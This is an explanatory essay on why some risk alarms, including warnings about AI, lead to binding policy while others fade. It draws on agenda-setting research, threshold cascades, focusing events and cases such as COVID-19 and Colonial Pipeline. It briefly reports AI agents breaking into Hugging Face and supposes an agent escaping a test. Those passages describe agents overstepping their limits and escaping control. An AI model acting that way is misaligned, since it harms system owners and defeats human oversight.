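# When AI Risk Produces Rapid Public and Government Action

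## What counts as mobilisation, and how to tell it from a brief alarm

Some alarms about large-scale risks lead within weeks or months to binding rules, public spending and changed habits, while others stay in the news for a while without changing the law. Political scientists have studied this difference since at least the early 1970s, mostly as a question of how issues reach the political agenda. People who work on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have taken it up more recently, because argument alone has not brought regulation and many of them expect that a "warning shot" will. A warning shot is an event short of catastrophe that makes people take a larger future risk seriously. Whether it is reasonable to expect regulation to follow one depends on what followed earlier alarms and on what counts as a response.

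The COVID-19 pandemic is the extreme case of a fast response. Italy ordered its population to stay at home on 9 March 2020, and the United Kingdom did the same on 23 March (*Effectiveness of social distancing measures and lockdowns for reducing transmission of COVID-19*). *A year of living distantly* (Phillips, Zhang and Petherick, 2021) tracked the change worldwide with a stringency index, which scores the strength of a country's closures and restrictions from 0 to 100. At the beginning of March, 90% of countries scored between 0 and 25. By the end of the month, 90% scored between 45 and 95, although most countries had not yet recorded a death from the disease. In April, almost 70% of countries had compulsory stay-at-home orders or curfews.

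Alarms about technology have seldom led to mobilisation. One example is the suspicion that the virus that causes COVID-19 had escaped from a research institute in Wuhan. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a list of historical cases involving technologies other than AI, reports some efforts to ban gain-of-function research (experiments that give a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily) but no significant policy change as of December 2023.

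### Mobilisation, brief alarm and salience

Mobilisation is a rise in attention followed by action that requires giving something up: binding rules, spending, new institutions or large changes in behaviour. A brief alarm is a rise in attention that fades without lasting action of this kind. Early on, a minister can express alarm and a company can welcome a debate without giving anything up, so nobody can tell a mobilisation from a brief alarm in the first week. Downs (1972) described a five-stage "issue-attention cycle" in the rise and decline of public interest. Both a mobilisation and a brief alarm may pass through its second stage, "alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm".

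The definition should include behaviour as well as laws, because people sometimes make large sacrifices before any law requires them to. In *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, Goolsbee and Syverson (2020) used mobile-phone records of visits to more than 2.25 million American businesses to compare places in the same commuting zone with different rules. Consumer traffic fell by 60 percentage points. Legal restrictions explained only 7 of those points, and the rest seemed to come from people's own fear of infection.

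Salience is the weight people give an issue relative to others, which is separate from their beliefs about it. Someone may be convinced that advanced AI is dangerous and still vote on the price of food. Pollsters usually try to measure salience by asking for the "most important problem" facing the country, but *On the Salience of Political Issues* (Wlezien, 2003) shows why the answers mislead. In its model, a voter gives each issue a weight *b* for its importance, and the weights add up to 1. How much of a problem the issue is depends on the distance |*S* − *Q*| between what she wants (*S*) and what she gets (*Q*). Asked for the most important problem, she names the issue with the largest product, *b* × |*S* − *Q*|. Suppose she gives national security a weight of 0.5 and AI a weight of 0.1, and policy is one unit from her wishes on national security and eight units on AI. The products are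 0.5 and 0.8, so she names AI, though she cares about it only a fifth as much as national security.

The data partly support him. In American polls from 1973 to 2000, Wlezien found that mentions of the economy rose when leading economic indicators weakened, and that mentions of foreign affairs rose with dislike of Russia. Rewording the question does not help much. In *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues*, Jennings and Wlezien (2011) compared it with a version that asks for the most important "issue". They got strikingly similar answers and concluded that a good measure of importance "remains elusive". An economic crisis can also distract voters from immigration for a time, even when nothing has changed to ease their concern about it, according to the political science site Good Authority. So a fall in the share of people who name AI as the top problem is weak evidence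 that they have stopped believing in the risk, because it may only mean that a recession has begun.

### A yardstick with four steps

The scale below makes it possible to compare responses to a reactor accident and to a chatbot. It has four steps: attention, a place on the official agenda, voluntary commitment, and binding or costly action. The first two steps follow Cobb and Elder (1971), who distinguished a "systemic agenda", all the controversies that a community regards as legitimate public concerns, from an "institutional agenda", the concrete items that a particular body has scheduled for serious consideration. They argued that the institutional agenda always lags because legislatures and courts have limited time, older unresolved items take up most of it, and a new issue needs the support of at least some of the officials who control the schedule. Public uproar therefore does not prove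 that officials have begun work on an issue.

To see how to use the scale, suppose a large battery installation on the edge of a town catches fire, and toxic smoke drives 8,000 people from their homes for two nights. The day of the fire is day 0.

| Step | What puts an episode on it | The invented battery fire |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Attention | News coverage, searches or survey mentions rise well above their usual level | Day 1: the fire leads the national news |
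| 2. Official agenda | A body with power to decide schedules the matter, as a hearing, a bill or a court case | Day 12: a parliamentary committee sets a date for a hearing |
| 3. Voluntary commitment | Firms or governments make a promise that nobody can enforce | Day 40: six manufacturers pledge to leave wider gaps between battery units |
| 4. Binding or costly action | A law with penalties, money spent, a new body with staff and powers, or a mass change in behaviour | Day 240: parliament passes a law on minimum distances, with fines |

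On day 240 this looks like a mobilisation. The scale requires a second check on day 970, two years after the highest step. If inspectors have visited most sites and fined two operators by then, the episode was a mobilisation, and it took 240 days. If instead a new government suspended the law before the first inspection and the batteries stayed as close together as before, it was a brief alarm, even though the first eight months were identical.

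An episode can skip steps and still count as mobilisation. American shoppers, for example, stayed at home without waiting for an order. Where a law takes effect long after its adoption, both dates matter, because the law requires nothing of anyone until it takes effect. Measures that end because the danger has receded still count as costly action. Phillips and colleagues report that the share of European countries with a stay-at-home order fell from over 60% in April 2020 to 5% by the middle of that summer, partly because infections had dropped, while contact tracing and economic support tended to stay in place much longer. That fall doesn't make March 2020 a brief alarm. The two-year interval is a convention, long enough for the news to have moved on and, in many countries, for a budget or an election to have taken place. Episodes too recent for the second look, including everything that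 happened in AI policy during 2026, can be included only provisionally.

The scale measures only cost and duration. A high ranking is not evidence that the action was wise or that it reduced the risk.

### Why AI risk is a hard case

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write text, produce software and analyse data without having been built specifically for any one of these tasks. An AI agent is a system that uses such a model to pursue a goal over many steps with little human direction, for example by browsing the web, running code or sending messages. Loss of control means AI systems acting against their operators' intentions in ways the operators cannot readily stop.

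Official definitions of loss of control differ in strictness. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), a paper that draws on safety engineering, compares two of them. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI refers to the risk that humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, required that systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) keeps the strict standard, under which regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. If an agent escapes a test and runs until engineers shut it down the next day, the incident arguably meets the European definition but clearly fails the stricter one, so two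 officials could disagree about whether a loss of control occurred.

This risk is difficult to mobilise on partly because its worst harms are forecasts. Most governments that closed their countries in March 2020 were also acting on a forecast, but they could see hospitals filling abroad, whereas no country is yet known to have lost control of its AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds that experts disagree greatly about how likely loss of control is and how severe it would be. The report nonetheless warns that managing it could take substantial advance preparation. Officials therefore face what the report calls an "evidence dilemma", because rules made early may rest on thin evidence, but waiting for proof may mean acting too late.

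The research has not resolved that dilemma. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026) treats the relative pace of AI capabilities and safety research as uncertain, but finds that safeguards are unlikely to keep up without deliberate intervention. It supports continued monitoring of the component abilities that would make loss of control possible, and notes that bodies such as the European Commission's AI Office must divide limited resources among several kinds of risk. A ministry can accept this case for steady work without treating the matter as urgent.

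Unlike a virus, frontier models also benefit many customers. The same planning ability that would make an agent hard to stop makes it useful to the business that pays for it. A rule strict enough to matter will therefore usually take away something people were content with.

### Two errors in comparing cases

Two errors can spoil a comparison between AI and past alarms. One is to rely on famous cases, which are often famous because action followed and so make action look normal. Of the twelve entries in AI Impacts' list, ten end in some definite change, such as a treaty, a new or tighter rule or the closure of reactors. Only the laboratory-leak suspicion and extreme weather events lack one. But AI Impacts set out to list key events that help to explain later policy, so the proportion that ended in change is not evidence of how often alarms lead to action.

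*How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes 1990) gives an example of the same mistake in the study of economic growth. Scholars had looked at a handful of fast-growing economies, typically Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, noticed that all their governments kept labour under tight control, and inferred that such control helps growth. Geddes scored developing countries on labour repression from 1 to 4 and compared the scores with growth between 1960 and 1982. Among East Asian countries alone, repression statistically accounted for 56% of the variation in growth. In the wider sample, which included slow growers, it accounted for 7%, and more repression went with slightly slower growth. Governments of stagnant economies had repressed unions just as often. The pattern behind the theory disappeared once the failures were included, though Geddes cautioned that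 so simple a test could not prove the theory false.

The same rule applies to alarms. If every disaster that led to a treaty had shocking pictures, that proves little until someone has checked for disasters with equally shocking pictures and no treaty. Geddes could work from lists of developing countries, but there is no comparable list of forgotten alarms, so researchers can't draw a random sample of them. The practical substitute is to compare matched cases, such as a nuclear accident that changed the law and one that did not, and to avoid quoting success rates.

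The other error is to credit an event with action that was already under way. By the end of September 1974, American utilities had deferred 70 reactors that they had ordered, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. That was four and a half years before the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Demand for electricity had dropped and inflation had made it hard to raise capital. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, gives a similar account, in which the oil embargo of 1973, recession, high interest rates and extensive new safety regulations all came before the accident, and the accident then hardened public opposition and intensified the regulator's scrutiny. Those effects are real, but the accident is usually credited with much more, namely ending the growth of nuclear power in the United States,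 where no new plant began construction for decades afterwards.

The same problem arose over a matter of days with American shoppers in 2020. Goolsbee and Syverson found that visits to businesses began to fall before the legal orders took effect, so anyone who compared April with February and credited the orders with the drop would have been badly wrong.

The way to avoid counting changes that were already under way is to record which rules were in force or in draft on day 0 and which way spending and behaviour were moving, then count only departures from that course. This changes the result for AI, because the European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. ChatGPT therefore cannot have been the reason for the bill, whatever effect it had on the final text.

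## Why attention jumps and then fades

Public attention to a danger rarely grows at the same rate as the danger. It can stay flat for years while a problem gets worse, rise steeply within days, and then fall although the problem remains. Researchers have proposed several explanations for the steep rise: institutions may respond only after many warnings have accumulated, people may wait for others to act first, and people may hide their views until it seems safe to share them. The best-known explanation for the decline is Downs's issue-attention cycle.

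### Institutions that respond late and then too strongly

Punctuated equilibrium, a theory proposed by the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones in 1993, holds that policy hardly changes for long periods and then changes a great deal in short bursts. *A Model of Choice for Public Policy* (Jones and Baumgartner, 2005) traces the pattern to how officials handle information. Officials have more of it than they can use, because interest groups, think tanks and agencies compete to supply it. An ideal official would combine many indicators, weight each by relevance and reliability, and adjust policy a little whenever the total moved. Real officials tend to concentrate on one indicator and neglect the others. The gap between policy and reality grows until they can't ignore it, and then they rush to catch up and often overcorrect. One of the article's examples is the abuse of prisoners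 at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, where policymakers treated plenty of information about problems as irrelevant until the press published photographs.

The rules of government add to the delay, because a new law needs the agreement of many people and its opponents have several chances to block it. Jones and Baumgartner call this institutional friction. In one of their computer simulations, a government receives a random signal in each period and responds fully only if that signal, plus any earlier signals it left unanswered, exceeds a threshold. In a simplified case, a problem worsens by one unit a year and the government does nothing until the fifth year, when it responds to all five units at once. Anyone who looked only at that year would think the response out of proportion. The response may even exceed the accumulated problem, since a strong signal attracts people who push for more action than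 the signal alone would justify. The pressure can also fall before it reaches the threshold, if later signals point in the other direction.

The main evidence comes from budgets. Jones and Baumgartner calculated inflation-adjusted annual percentage changes in categories of American federal spending from 1947 to 2003 and counted how often changes of each size occurred. If officials had adjusted spending in proportion to many separate causes, the changes should have followed a normal distribution, or bell curve, because the sum of many influences tends towards that shape even when the individual influences don't have it. The actual distribution has a taller peak and fatter tails, which means that tiny and huge changes are more common than the bell curve predicts and moderate changes are less common. Other studies the article cites found similar distributions in the budgets of American cities,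 Britain, Germany, Danish local governments and Texas school districts.

Statisticians measure how fat the tails are with kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when extreme values are more common. Jones and Baumgartner used it to test whether concentrating on one indicator could fatten the tails. They generated 10,000 random values for each of five indicators, none of which was normally distributed. When all five had equal weight, their sum was close to normal, with a kurtosis of 2.94. When one had a weight of 0.8 and the other four had 0.05 each, kurtosis rose to 5.65. The indicators were no more extreme than before, so the unequal weights alone fattened the tails.

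The budget data are good evidence that governments do not respond in proportion to events, but weaker evidence for any particular explanation of why. Jones and Baumgartner acknowledge that the mathematical function they used for friction in some simulations was arbitrary, and *Explaining Punctuations* (2013) considers several possible sources of large budget changes.

Friction also varies between the stages of policymaking. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues, 2009) covers several decades of government activity in the United States, Belgium and Denmark. In all three countries, friction was greater at later stages. An alarm should therefore lead to a hearing more easily than to a law.

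Simulating friction alone did not fully reproduce the American budget data. The simulated distribution had a lower peak and thinner tails than the real one. Jones and Baumgartner attributed much of the difference to leaving out cascades, in which one person's action prompts another's.

### Threshold cascades

In a threshold cascade, each person acts once enough others have, so a small change can lead a whole group to act. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) defines a person's threshold as the number of others who must act before that person does. The threshold depends on what the person expects to gain or lose by acting. Someone afraid of arrest may join a riot of fifty people but not one of five, because the police are less likely to catch any one person in a larger crowd.

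His example is a crowd of 100 people in a square, with thresholds running from 0 to 99 and one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window without waiting for anybody. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins in. Two rioters are enough for the person with threshold 2, and the chain continues until all 100 are rioting.

If the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2, the first person still breaks a window, but the riot stops there because everybody else needs to see at least two rioters. The average threshold rises from 49.50 to 49.51, and the number of rioters falls from 100 to 1. Granovetter imagined newspapers describing a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although the crowds were almost identical.

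If *r*(*t*) is the share of the group that has acted by time *t*, and *F*(*x*) is the share of people whose threshold is *x* or lower, then *r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*)). The share stops changing when *F*(*r*) = *r*. In the original crowd that happens only when everyone is rioting, and in the altered crowd it happens at 1%.

Sudden jumps can also occur with less evenly spaced thresholds. Granovetter also tried thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. When they lie close to the average, only a few people ever riot. As the spread increases, the eventual number of rioters rises gradually to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2. The average stays the same, but the slightly wider spread adds just enough people with low thresholds to keep the chain going.

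Chance also matters. Suppose thresholds in a large city are spread evenly from 0 to 99% and crowds of 100 gather at random. Granovetter calculated that about 37% of the crowds would contain nobody with a threshold of 0, so no riot would start. Another 14% would contain one such person but nobody with a threshold of 1%, so the riot would end with one rioter. Two cities with the same mix of thresholds could therefore have very different histories of unrest.

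The same arithmetic applies to any yes-or-no choice that depends on how many others have already said yes. A legislator may support a bill once twenty colleagues do, and a company may accept a safety rule once its main competitors have. If so, alarm that leads to no action is poor evidence that most legislators or companies were indifferent, because many may have been waiting for just one more to act before they did.

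### Hidden opinions and common knowledge

Members of Granovetter's crowd can see who is rioting, but not what other people think. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) uses this difference to explain why some major revolutions took everyone by surprise. People who come to dislike their government tend to hide it while the opposition looks weak. Kuran calls this preference falsification, which means expressing a preference in public that differs from the one held in private. It makes the opposition look weaker than it is, which gives other opponents a reason to keep quiet too. A minor event that makes the opposition seem slightly larger can then persuade a few people to speak, which makes it seem larger still. A government that had looked unshakeable may quickly lose its support. In an interview with Persuasion, Kuran mentions that only weeks before the February Revolution of 1917, Lenin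 told an audience that he would never see the great revolution.

Whether people speak depends partly on common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose ten engineers at a company all privately think a product is unsafe, but each will say so openly only if she expects at least five colleagues to do the same. A consultant interviews them and sends each a confidential note saying all ten are worried. This may change nothing, because each engineer now knows what her colleagues think but doesn't know whether they received a note, so she can't be confident that they will speak. If the consultant instead announces the result in a meeting all ten attend, everyone can see that everyone else has heard it. All ten may then speak up, even though their opinions of the product haven't changed.

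Granovetter described a similar obstacle, which the sociologist Robert Merton called "pluralistic ignorance". If villagers who use contraception keep it secret because they fear being known as one of a small minority, the number of users may already exceed many other villagers' thresholds without anyone noticing. A public act such as a televised hearing or an open letter can remove this obstacle, because each worried person learns from it that others are worried and that those others have seen it too. AI researchers' public warnings in 2026 could therefore have influenced colleagues who learned nothing new about the risks from them.

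This mechanism requires speaking out to be risky. It therefore fits employees, officials and companies better than the general public, since most people can safely tell a pollster that they fear AI.

### Why attention declines

The five stages of Downs's cycle are:

1. **The pre-problem stage.** The problem exists, and is often worse than it will be later, but only some experts or interest groups are alarmed.
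2. **Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm.** Often after a dramatic series of events, the public becomes aware of the problem and believes that society can solve it fairly quickly.
3. **Realising the cost of significant progress.** People gradually learn that a solution would need a lot of money and large sacrifices, partly because the arrangements that cause the problem also benefit millions. Cars, for example, cause congestion and smog, but they also let people travel.
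4. **Gradual decline of intense public interest.** Some people become discouraged, some feel threatened and suppress the thought, and others get bored. Another issue is usually entering its second stage by this time and draws attention away.
5. **The post-problem stage.** Interest stays low, with occasional revivals. Institutions and programmes that governments created during the peak almost always survive.

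Downs thought a problem was likely to go through the cycle if most people did not suffer from it directly, its causes benefited a majority or a powerful minority, and it was not exciting in itself or was no longer exciting. Loss of control over frontier AI probably meets the first two conditions, and whether it stays exciting may depend on how often incidents occur.

He was writing about American domestic issues, but attention to disasters abroad seems to follow a similar course. Salon (2010) compared *New York Times* stories about Hurricane Katrina, the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami and the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, and concluded that the cycle applied to them too.

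Downs relied on his own observation rather than systematic measurement. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested for the cycle using 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the American federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation, sorted by policy area and decade. Almost every area had a clear peak decade. The peak was sharpest for the environment, where 67% of changes fell in the 1970s (which the paper extends to mid-1982), and flattest for natural resources, where the peak decade had 29%. In areas that peaked in the 1940s and 1960s, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak than before it. This supports Downs's claim that a problem does not return to its earlier obscurity once it has had the public's attention.

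They also compared these peaks with Gallup polls on the most important problem facing the country. In seven of the twelve policy areas the polls covered, organisational activity peaked in the same decade as public concern, and in four others it peaked in the decade after. Welfare was the only area where organisational activity peaked first. This is some evidence that governments respond to the public, but a decade is a very coarse unit of time, and a government can reorganise its offices without changing what they do.

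An analysis of 268 scholarly histories of American domestic policy since 1945, reported by Good Authority, is less encouraging. It found that significant laws, executive orders, agency rules and court decisions on an issue were no more likely when the public considered it the country's most important problem than at other times. The two findings are compatible, because a peak in public concern and a burst of new agencies can fall in the same decade and still be years apart. The weak correlation is evidence against the idea that attention usually brings action, but rare and extreme surges, such as the one in March 2020, could still have large effects.

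Peters and Hogwood also noted an exception to the cycle. When attention follows an ongoing external crisis, boredom does not end it in the same way. For example, boredom did not end public attention to the Second World War. An incident that engineers contain in a day gives the public no comparable reason to keep watching.

### How long attention lasts

The rate at which attention declines matters a great deal for legislation, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose officials will act on a problem only while public attention is above a certain level, an event lifts attention to 8 times that level, and attention then halves every 3 weeks. Attention will fall to 4 times the level after 3 weeks, twice the level after 6 weeks, and the level itself after 9 weeks. In general, *T* = *h* × log₂(*m*), where *T* is the time above the level, *h* is the half-life and *m* is the peak as a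 multiple of the level.

Most legislation takes longer than that. The EU's AI Act took more than nineteen months, and even the imaginary law on battery installations took 240 days.

A larger shock prolongs attention only slightly. Doubling the peak from 8 to 16 times the necessary level adds one half-life of 3 weeks, so attention lasts 12 weeks instead of 9. To last 240 days at the same rate of decline, it would have to start at more than 2,700 times the necessary level. Slower decline has a much larger effect, since a half-life of 6 weeks would double the original 9 weeks to 18. Repeated events also prolong attention. If a second event of the same size occurs in week 6, when attention has fallen to twice the necessary level, attention rises to 10 times that level and stays above it until about week 16.

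Real attention does not decline this smoothly, and officials do not necessarily stop work when it falls. A committee that has begun drafting a bill may finish it after newspapers have stopped covering the issue. Peters and Hogwood observed that Downs left it unclear whether the public realises the cost of a solution before or after the government acts. The order matters a lot because an agency that already exists does not disappear when people learn what it costs.

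Governments can also act faster than the calculation implies if they need no new law, or during a policy window, a short period when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide. Many of the stay-at-home orders of 2020 took only days or weeks to issue.

### Whether the models can predict anything

Critics object that these models explain jumps after the fact but predict them poorly. After any riot, someone can work out a set of thresholds that would have produced it. Granovetter conceded that thresholds are hard to measure before people act, and that inferring them from the order in which people acted is circular. Kuran's theory has a similar problem, because people conceal the private opinions that matter most. Punctuated equilibrium does not predict which part of the budget will jump next year.

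Jones and Baumgartner reply that a theory of policy change should explain the whole distribution of changes, because some particular event will seem to explain any single large change. This makes their theory testable, since budget changes that followed a bell curve would have counted heavily against it. Their reply is good enough for judging whether large jumps are more common than gradual adjustment would produce, but it is little help to an official who wants to know whether the next AI incident will cause one.

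Kuran answers that his theory predicts surprise. In the *Persuasion* interview he says that if people's preferences were written on their foreheads, observers could easily see a revolution coming. His answer is consistent, but it makes the theory hard to refute unless researchers can learn what people privately believed, for example through anonymous surveys.

Granovetter reports a 1977 study by David Dozier that tested the threshold model more directly. Dozier had records of the month in which women in 23 Korean villages first used family planning between 1964 and 1973. He used 18 villages to estimate how a woman's threshold depended on her characteristics, then predicted what would happen in the other five. When the characteristics explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, the model did worse than standard methods. Above that point it did far better, and many predictions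 were almost exactly right. Granovetter advised caution because some of the characteristics could not have been measured before the period began, so a forecaster working at the time would not have had them.

The model's extreme sensitivity to small differences may also be partly an artefact of its assumption that people follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes the outcome less sensitive to the exact composition of the group, and therefore more predictable. In the altered crowd of 100, for instance, one of the two people with a threshold of 2 might impulsively join after seeing a single rioter, and the chain would resume. A forecaster would then need to know only roughly how many people were close to acting, although even that may be hard to find out about legislators or AI companies.

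## Triggering events: suddenness, visible harm and a clear cause

A threshold cascade needs somebody to act first, and in politics the first move often follows an event. Political scientists call an event that abruptly draws attention to a problem a "focusing event". Thomas Birkland, who did most to make the term precise, set five criteria: the event is sudden, it is fairly uncommon, it causes harm or reveals that greater harm is possible later, the harm falls mainly on a particular place or community, and the public and policymakers learn of the event at almost the same time.

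The timing matters because an agency or company that learns of a problem months before anyone else can fix it quietly or prepare an account that makes it look minor. It loses that advantage if everyone finds out at once. With AI incidents, this often doesn't happen, because much of the evidence is in the developer's own logs. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but the public learned of OpenAI's part in it only on 21 July, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026).

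### Warning shots, fire alarms and risk awareness moments

Birkland's criteria for a focusing event cover the event itself and how people learn about it, while a warning shot is an event that makes people take a larger future risk seriously. A flood can be a focusing event without changing anyone's view of future floods. A laboratory result that only specialists read could be a warning shot for them, but it wouldn't be a focusing event. Some writers use "warning shot" only for events that bring political change. Under that definition, the claim that a warning shot will bring regulation is true by definition, so it doesn't help predict which events will lead to regulation.

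Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, popularised a third term, "fire alarm", in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He began with a psychology experiment in which smoke seeped into a waiting room. 75% of people sitting alone reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm is useful mainly because it creates common knowledge of a fire, so people can leave without looking foolish. He expected no equivalent for AI, and thought people waiting for one would wait until it was too late.

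Katja Grace of AI Impacts disputed this in *Beyond Fire Alarms* (2021). She doubted that fear of embarrassment explains most inaction, and pointed out that groups often deal with dangers that have no alarm. Evidence can also build up until ignoring it becomes embarrassing. The closures of March 2020 partly support her, because many people stayed at home before their governments told them to. But they could see others doing the same, which is the kind of social signal Yudkowsky had in mind.

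Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, proposed the term "risk awareness moment" for the point after which a relevant audience is so concerned about extreme AI risks that extreme measures become possible, though not inevitable. The concern can have any cause, such as an AI failure or a book, and can grow suddenly or slowly. Using the term also requires specifying the audience. An agreement between AI laboratories might need only their leaders to be alarmed, but a national law would need people in government and perhaps voters to be alarmed. A state of opinion is harder to date than an event, though, and observers may recognise the moment only after someone has taken an extreme measure.

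The four terms therefore describe different things. Birkland's term, "focusing event", is the most useful for comparing cases because a researcher can check in the first week whether an incident was one, but has to wait to find out whether it changed anyone's mind.

### What focusing events do to the agenda

*Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) compared natural disasters (earthquakes and hurricanes) with industrial accidents (oil spills and nuclear plant accidents) in the United States. Birkland used testimony to congressional committees to track how the issues discussed in a policy field, and the people taking part, changed after an event. Most focusing events changed the dominant issues. They could also lead interest groups to mobilise, and groups often tried to widen or contain the debate afterwards.

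He explained the differences between the fields by who belonged to each policy community and what the events were like. Earthquake policy had seismologists and engineers who could use each earthquake to argue for research and stronger buildings. Hurricanes struck more often, but few comparable advocates pushed for prevention, so much of the discussion afterwards was about relief for the victims. A disaster can therefore bring a region a lot of money without starting a debate about preventing the next one.

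Oil spills set organised environmental groups against an identifiable company and produced photographs of oil-covered birds. The tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska on 24 March 1989. Congress had argued about oil-spill liability for more than a decade, but passed the Oil Pollution Act within seventeen months of the accident. Nuclear power also had organised opponents, but accidents were rare and their harm was harder to see. After Three Mile Island, people living near the plant could not see or smell radiation, and supporters and opponents of nuclear power disagreed about whether it had hurt anyone.

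The comparison suggests that an event has more effect where a group is ready to explain it and demand something specific. The comparison is weaker evidence about laws, since a hearing is only the second step on the four-step scale. Four fields in one country also give little basis for predicting what will happen in a fifth. The later encyclopedia article *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* cautions that focusing events work differently at different times and in different policy domains.

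### A test in 85 countries

Disasters do not seem to lead to reform in most cases. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) examined 85 countries and found no tendency for those that had just suffered unusually bad disasters to improve their policies more than others.

Their policy data came from the Hyogo Framework for Action, a United Nations programme adopted in 2005 to reduce the risk from natural hazards. Governments scored their own progress from 1 to 5 on 22 activities, such as early warning and public education. The researchers averaged each country's scores for 2007–2011 and for 2011–2015, and treated the difference between the two averages as policy change. They took four measures of natural hazards in 2007–2011 from an international disaster database: the number of events, the number of deaths, the number of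 people affected and the economic losses.

They compared each country with its own history, because an event that is ordinary in one place may be shocking in another. For each measure, they divided the average for 2007–2011 by the country's long-term average, so a score above 1 meant an unusually bad period. Australia, for example, had 21 deaths from floods and storms and scored 2.94. Canada had 15 and scored only 0.41, since it had lost more people in earlier years. Policy shifted little in either country, with changes of 0 in Australia and 0.05 in Canada.

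Across the whole sample, the correlation between hazards and policy change was very weak and slightly negative. The result was similar whether the long-term average covered 10, 20, 30 or 40 years, and whether countries had started with high or low scores. Even so, about three-quarters of the countries reported some improvement over the period. Recent disasters do not explain this improvement, though the programme itself may.

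Individual countries varied a great deal. Chile and Japan, both rich, had economic losses of 5.47 and 3.40 times their 30-year averages, respectively. Chile reported a policy change of 0.85, the second-largest in the sample, while Japan reported no change, although its losses included the March 2011 earthquake and tsunami and the Fukushima nuclear disaster.

Japan's score also shows a weakness in the measure. In 2012 the country replaced its nuclear regulator with a more independent body, a substantial reform, yet its score stayed the same. The scores are officials' own ratings of their progress on a fixed list of activities, and no outside body verified them. Nohrstedt and colleagues argue that governments had little reason to exaggerate, because neither money nor penalties depended on the result. But even honest ratings would miss a reform prompted by a disaster if the list omitted it.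 The study also covers only national policy, and not every country reported in every round.

The study also does not directly test whether rare, extreme disasters bring reform, though Birkland's criteria describe sudden and uncommon events. The database includes any disaster that killed at least 10 people, affected at least 100, or led to a state of emergency or a call for international aid. The study averages these over several years, so a series of moderate floods could produce the same score as one catastrophe. The study is still strong evidence against the broader belief that more harm usually produces more policy.

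The two studies are compatible. Birkland looked at agendas after prominent events, whereas Nohrstedt and colleagues looked at policy after all recorded events, including many little known outside their region. Proposals also face more obstacles at later stages of policymaking, which may explain the rest of the difference.

### Two attacks on energy supplies

Cyberattacks are a closer comparison with AI incidents, because the public cannot see the attack, only what stops working. On 23 December 2015, attackers broke into the systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut power to about 230,000 people for a few hours. Specialists regarded the attack as a serious advance because the attackers had taken remote control of equipment on a working grid. American officials sent a team to investigate and warned their own power companies, but the attack left little lasting impression outside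 the security community.

The attack on Colonial Pipeline in May 2021 was technically less impressive. The company carried petrol, diesel and jet fuel to the south-eastern and eastern United States. Criminals encrypted its business computers, including billing systems, and demanded a ransom. They never reached the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the pipeline down as a precaution and paid about $4.4 million. Drivers queued for petrol, many bought more than they needed, and thousands of filling stations ran out.

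The attack became known on 7 May, and by 28 May the federal Transportation Security Administration, which is responsible for pipeline as well as airport security, had ordered major pipeline operators to report cyber incidents within 12 hours and to appoint a coordinator who could be reached at any time. Before the attack, the agency had relied on voluntary guidelines. A second order in July required specific protective measures. The agency renewed the main requirements in 2022 and 2023, so the episode passes the two-year check and counts as a mobilisation.

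The executive order on cybersecurity that President Biden signed on 12 May should not count as a result of the pipeline attack. His administration had been preparing it since an earlier espionage campaign, in which hackers entered government networks through SolarWinds software. The pipeline attack may have affected the order's timing and publicity.

The most obvious difference between the attacks is that the 2015 attack cut off Ukrainians' electricity, while the 2021 attack left Americans queuing for petrol. Disruption to American routines mattered more in American politics than damage to equipment. But comparing the two attacks cannot show that visibility caused the difference in the American response, because other conditions differed too. American electricity companies already had mandatory cybersecurity standards in 2015, so the Ukrainian attack exposed a less obvious gap in the law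 than the attack on Colonial did. The earlier espionage campaign had also put cybersecurity on the agenda before May 2021, and the pipeline regulator already had the legal power to issue orders.

Attribution was also quicker in the American case. The FBI named a criminal group, DarkSide, on 10 May 2021. Ukraine's security service blamed Russia soon after the 2015 attack, but American prosecutors did not charge Russian military officers over it until October 2020, when few people remembered it.

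### Causal stories

Attribution is the public judgement of what, and who, caused an event. It often forms before an investigation reports its findings, and it can differ from them. In *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (1989), the political scientist Deborah Stone argued that people regard a bad situation as a political problem once they see it as the result of human action rather than fate. The accepted account of the cause determines who is blamed and who has to change, so political actors compete to have their own account accepted.

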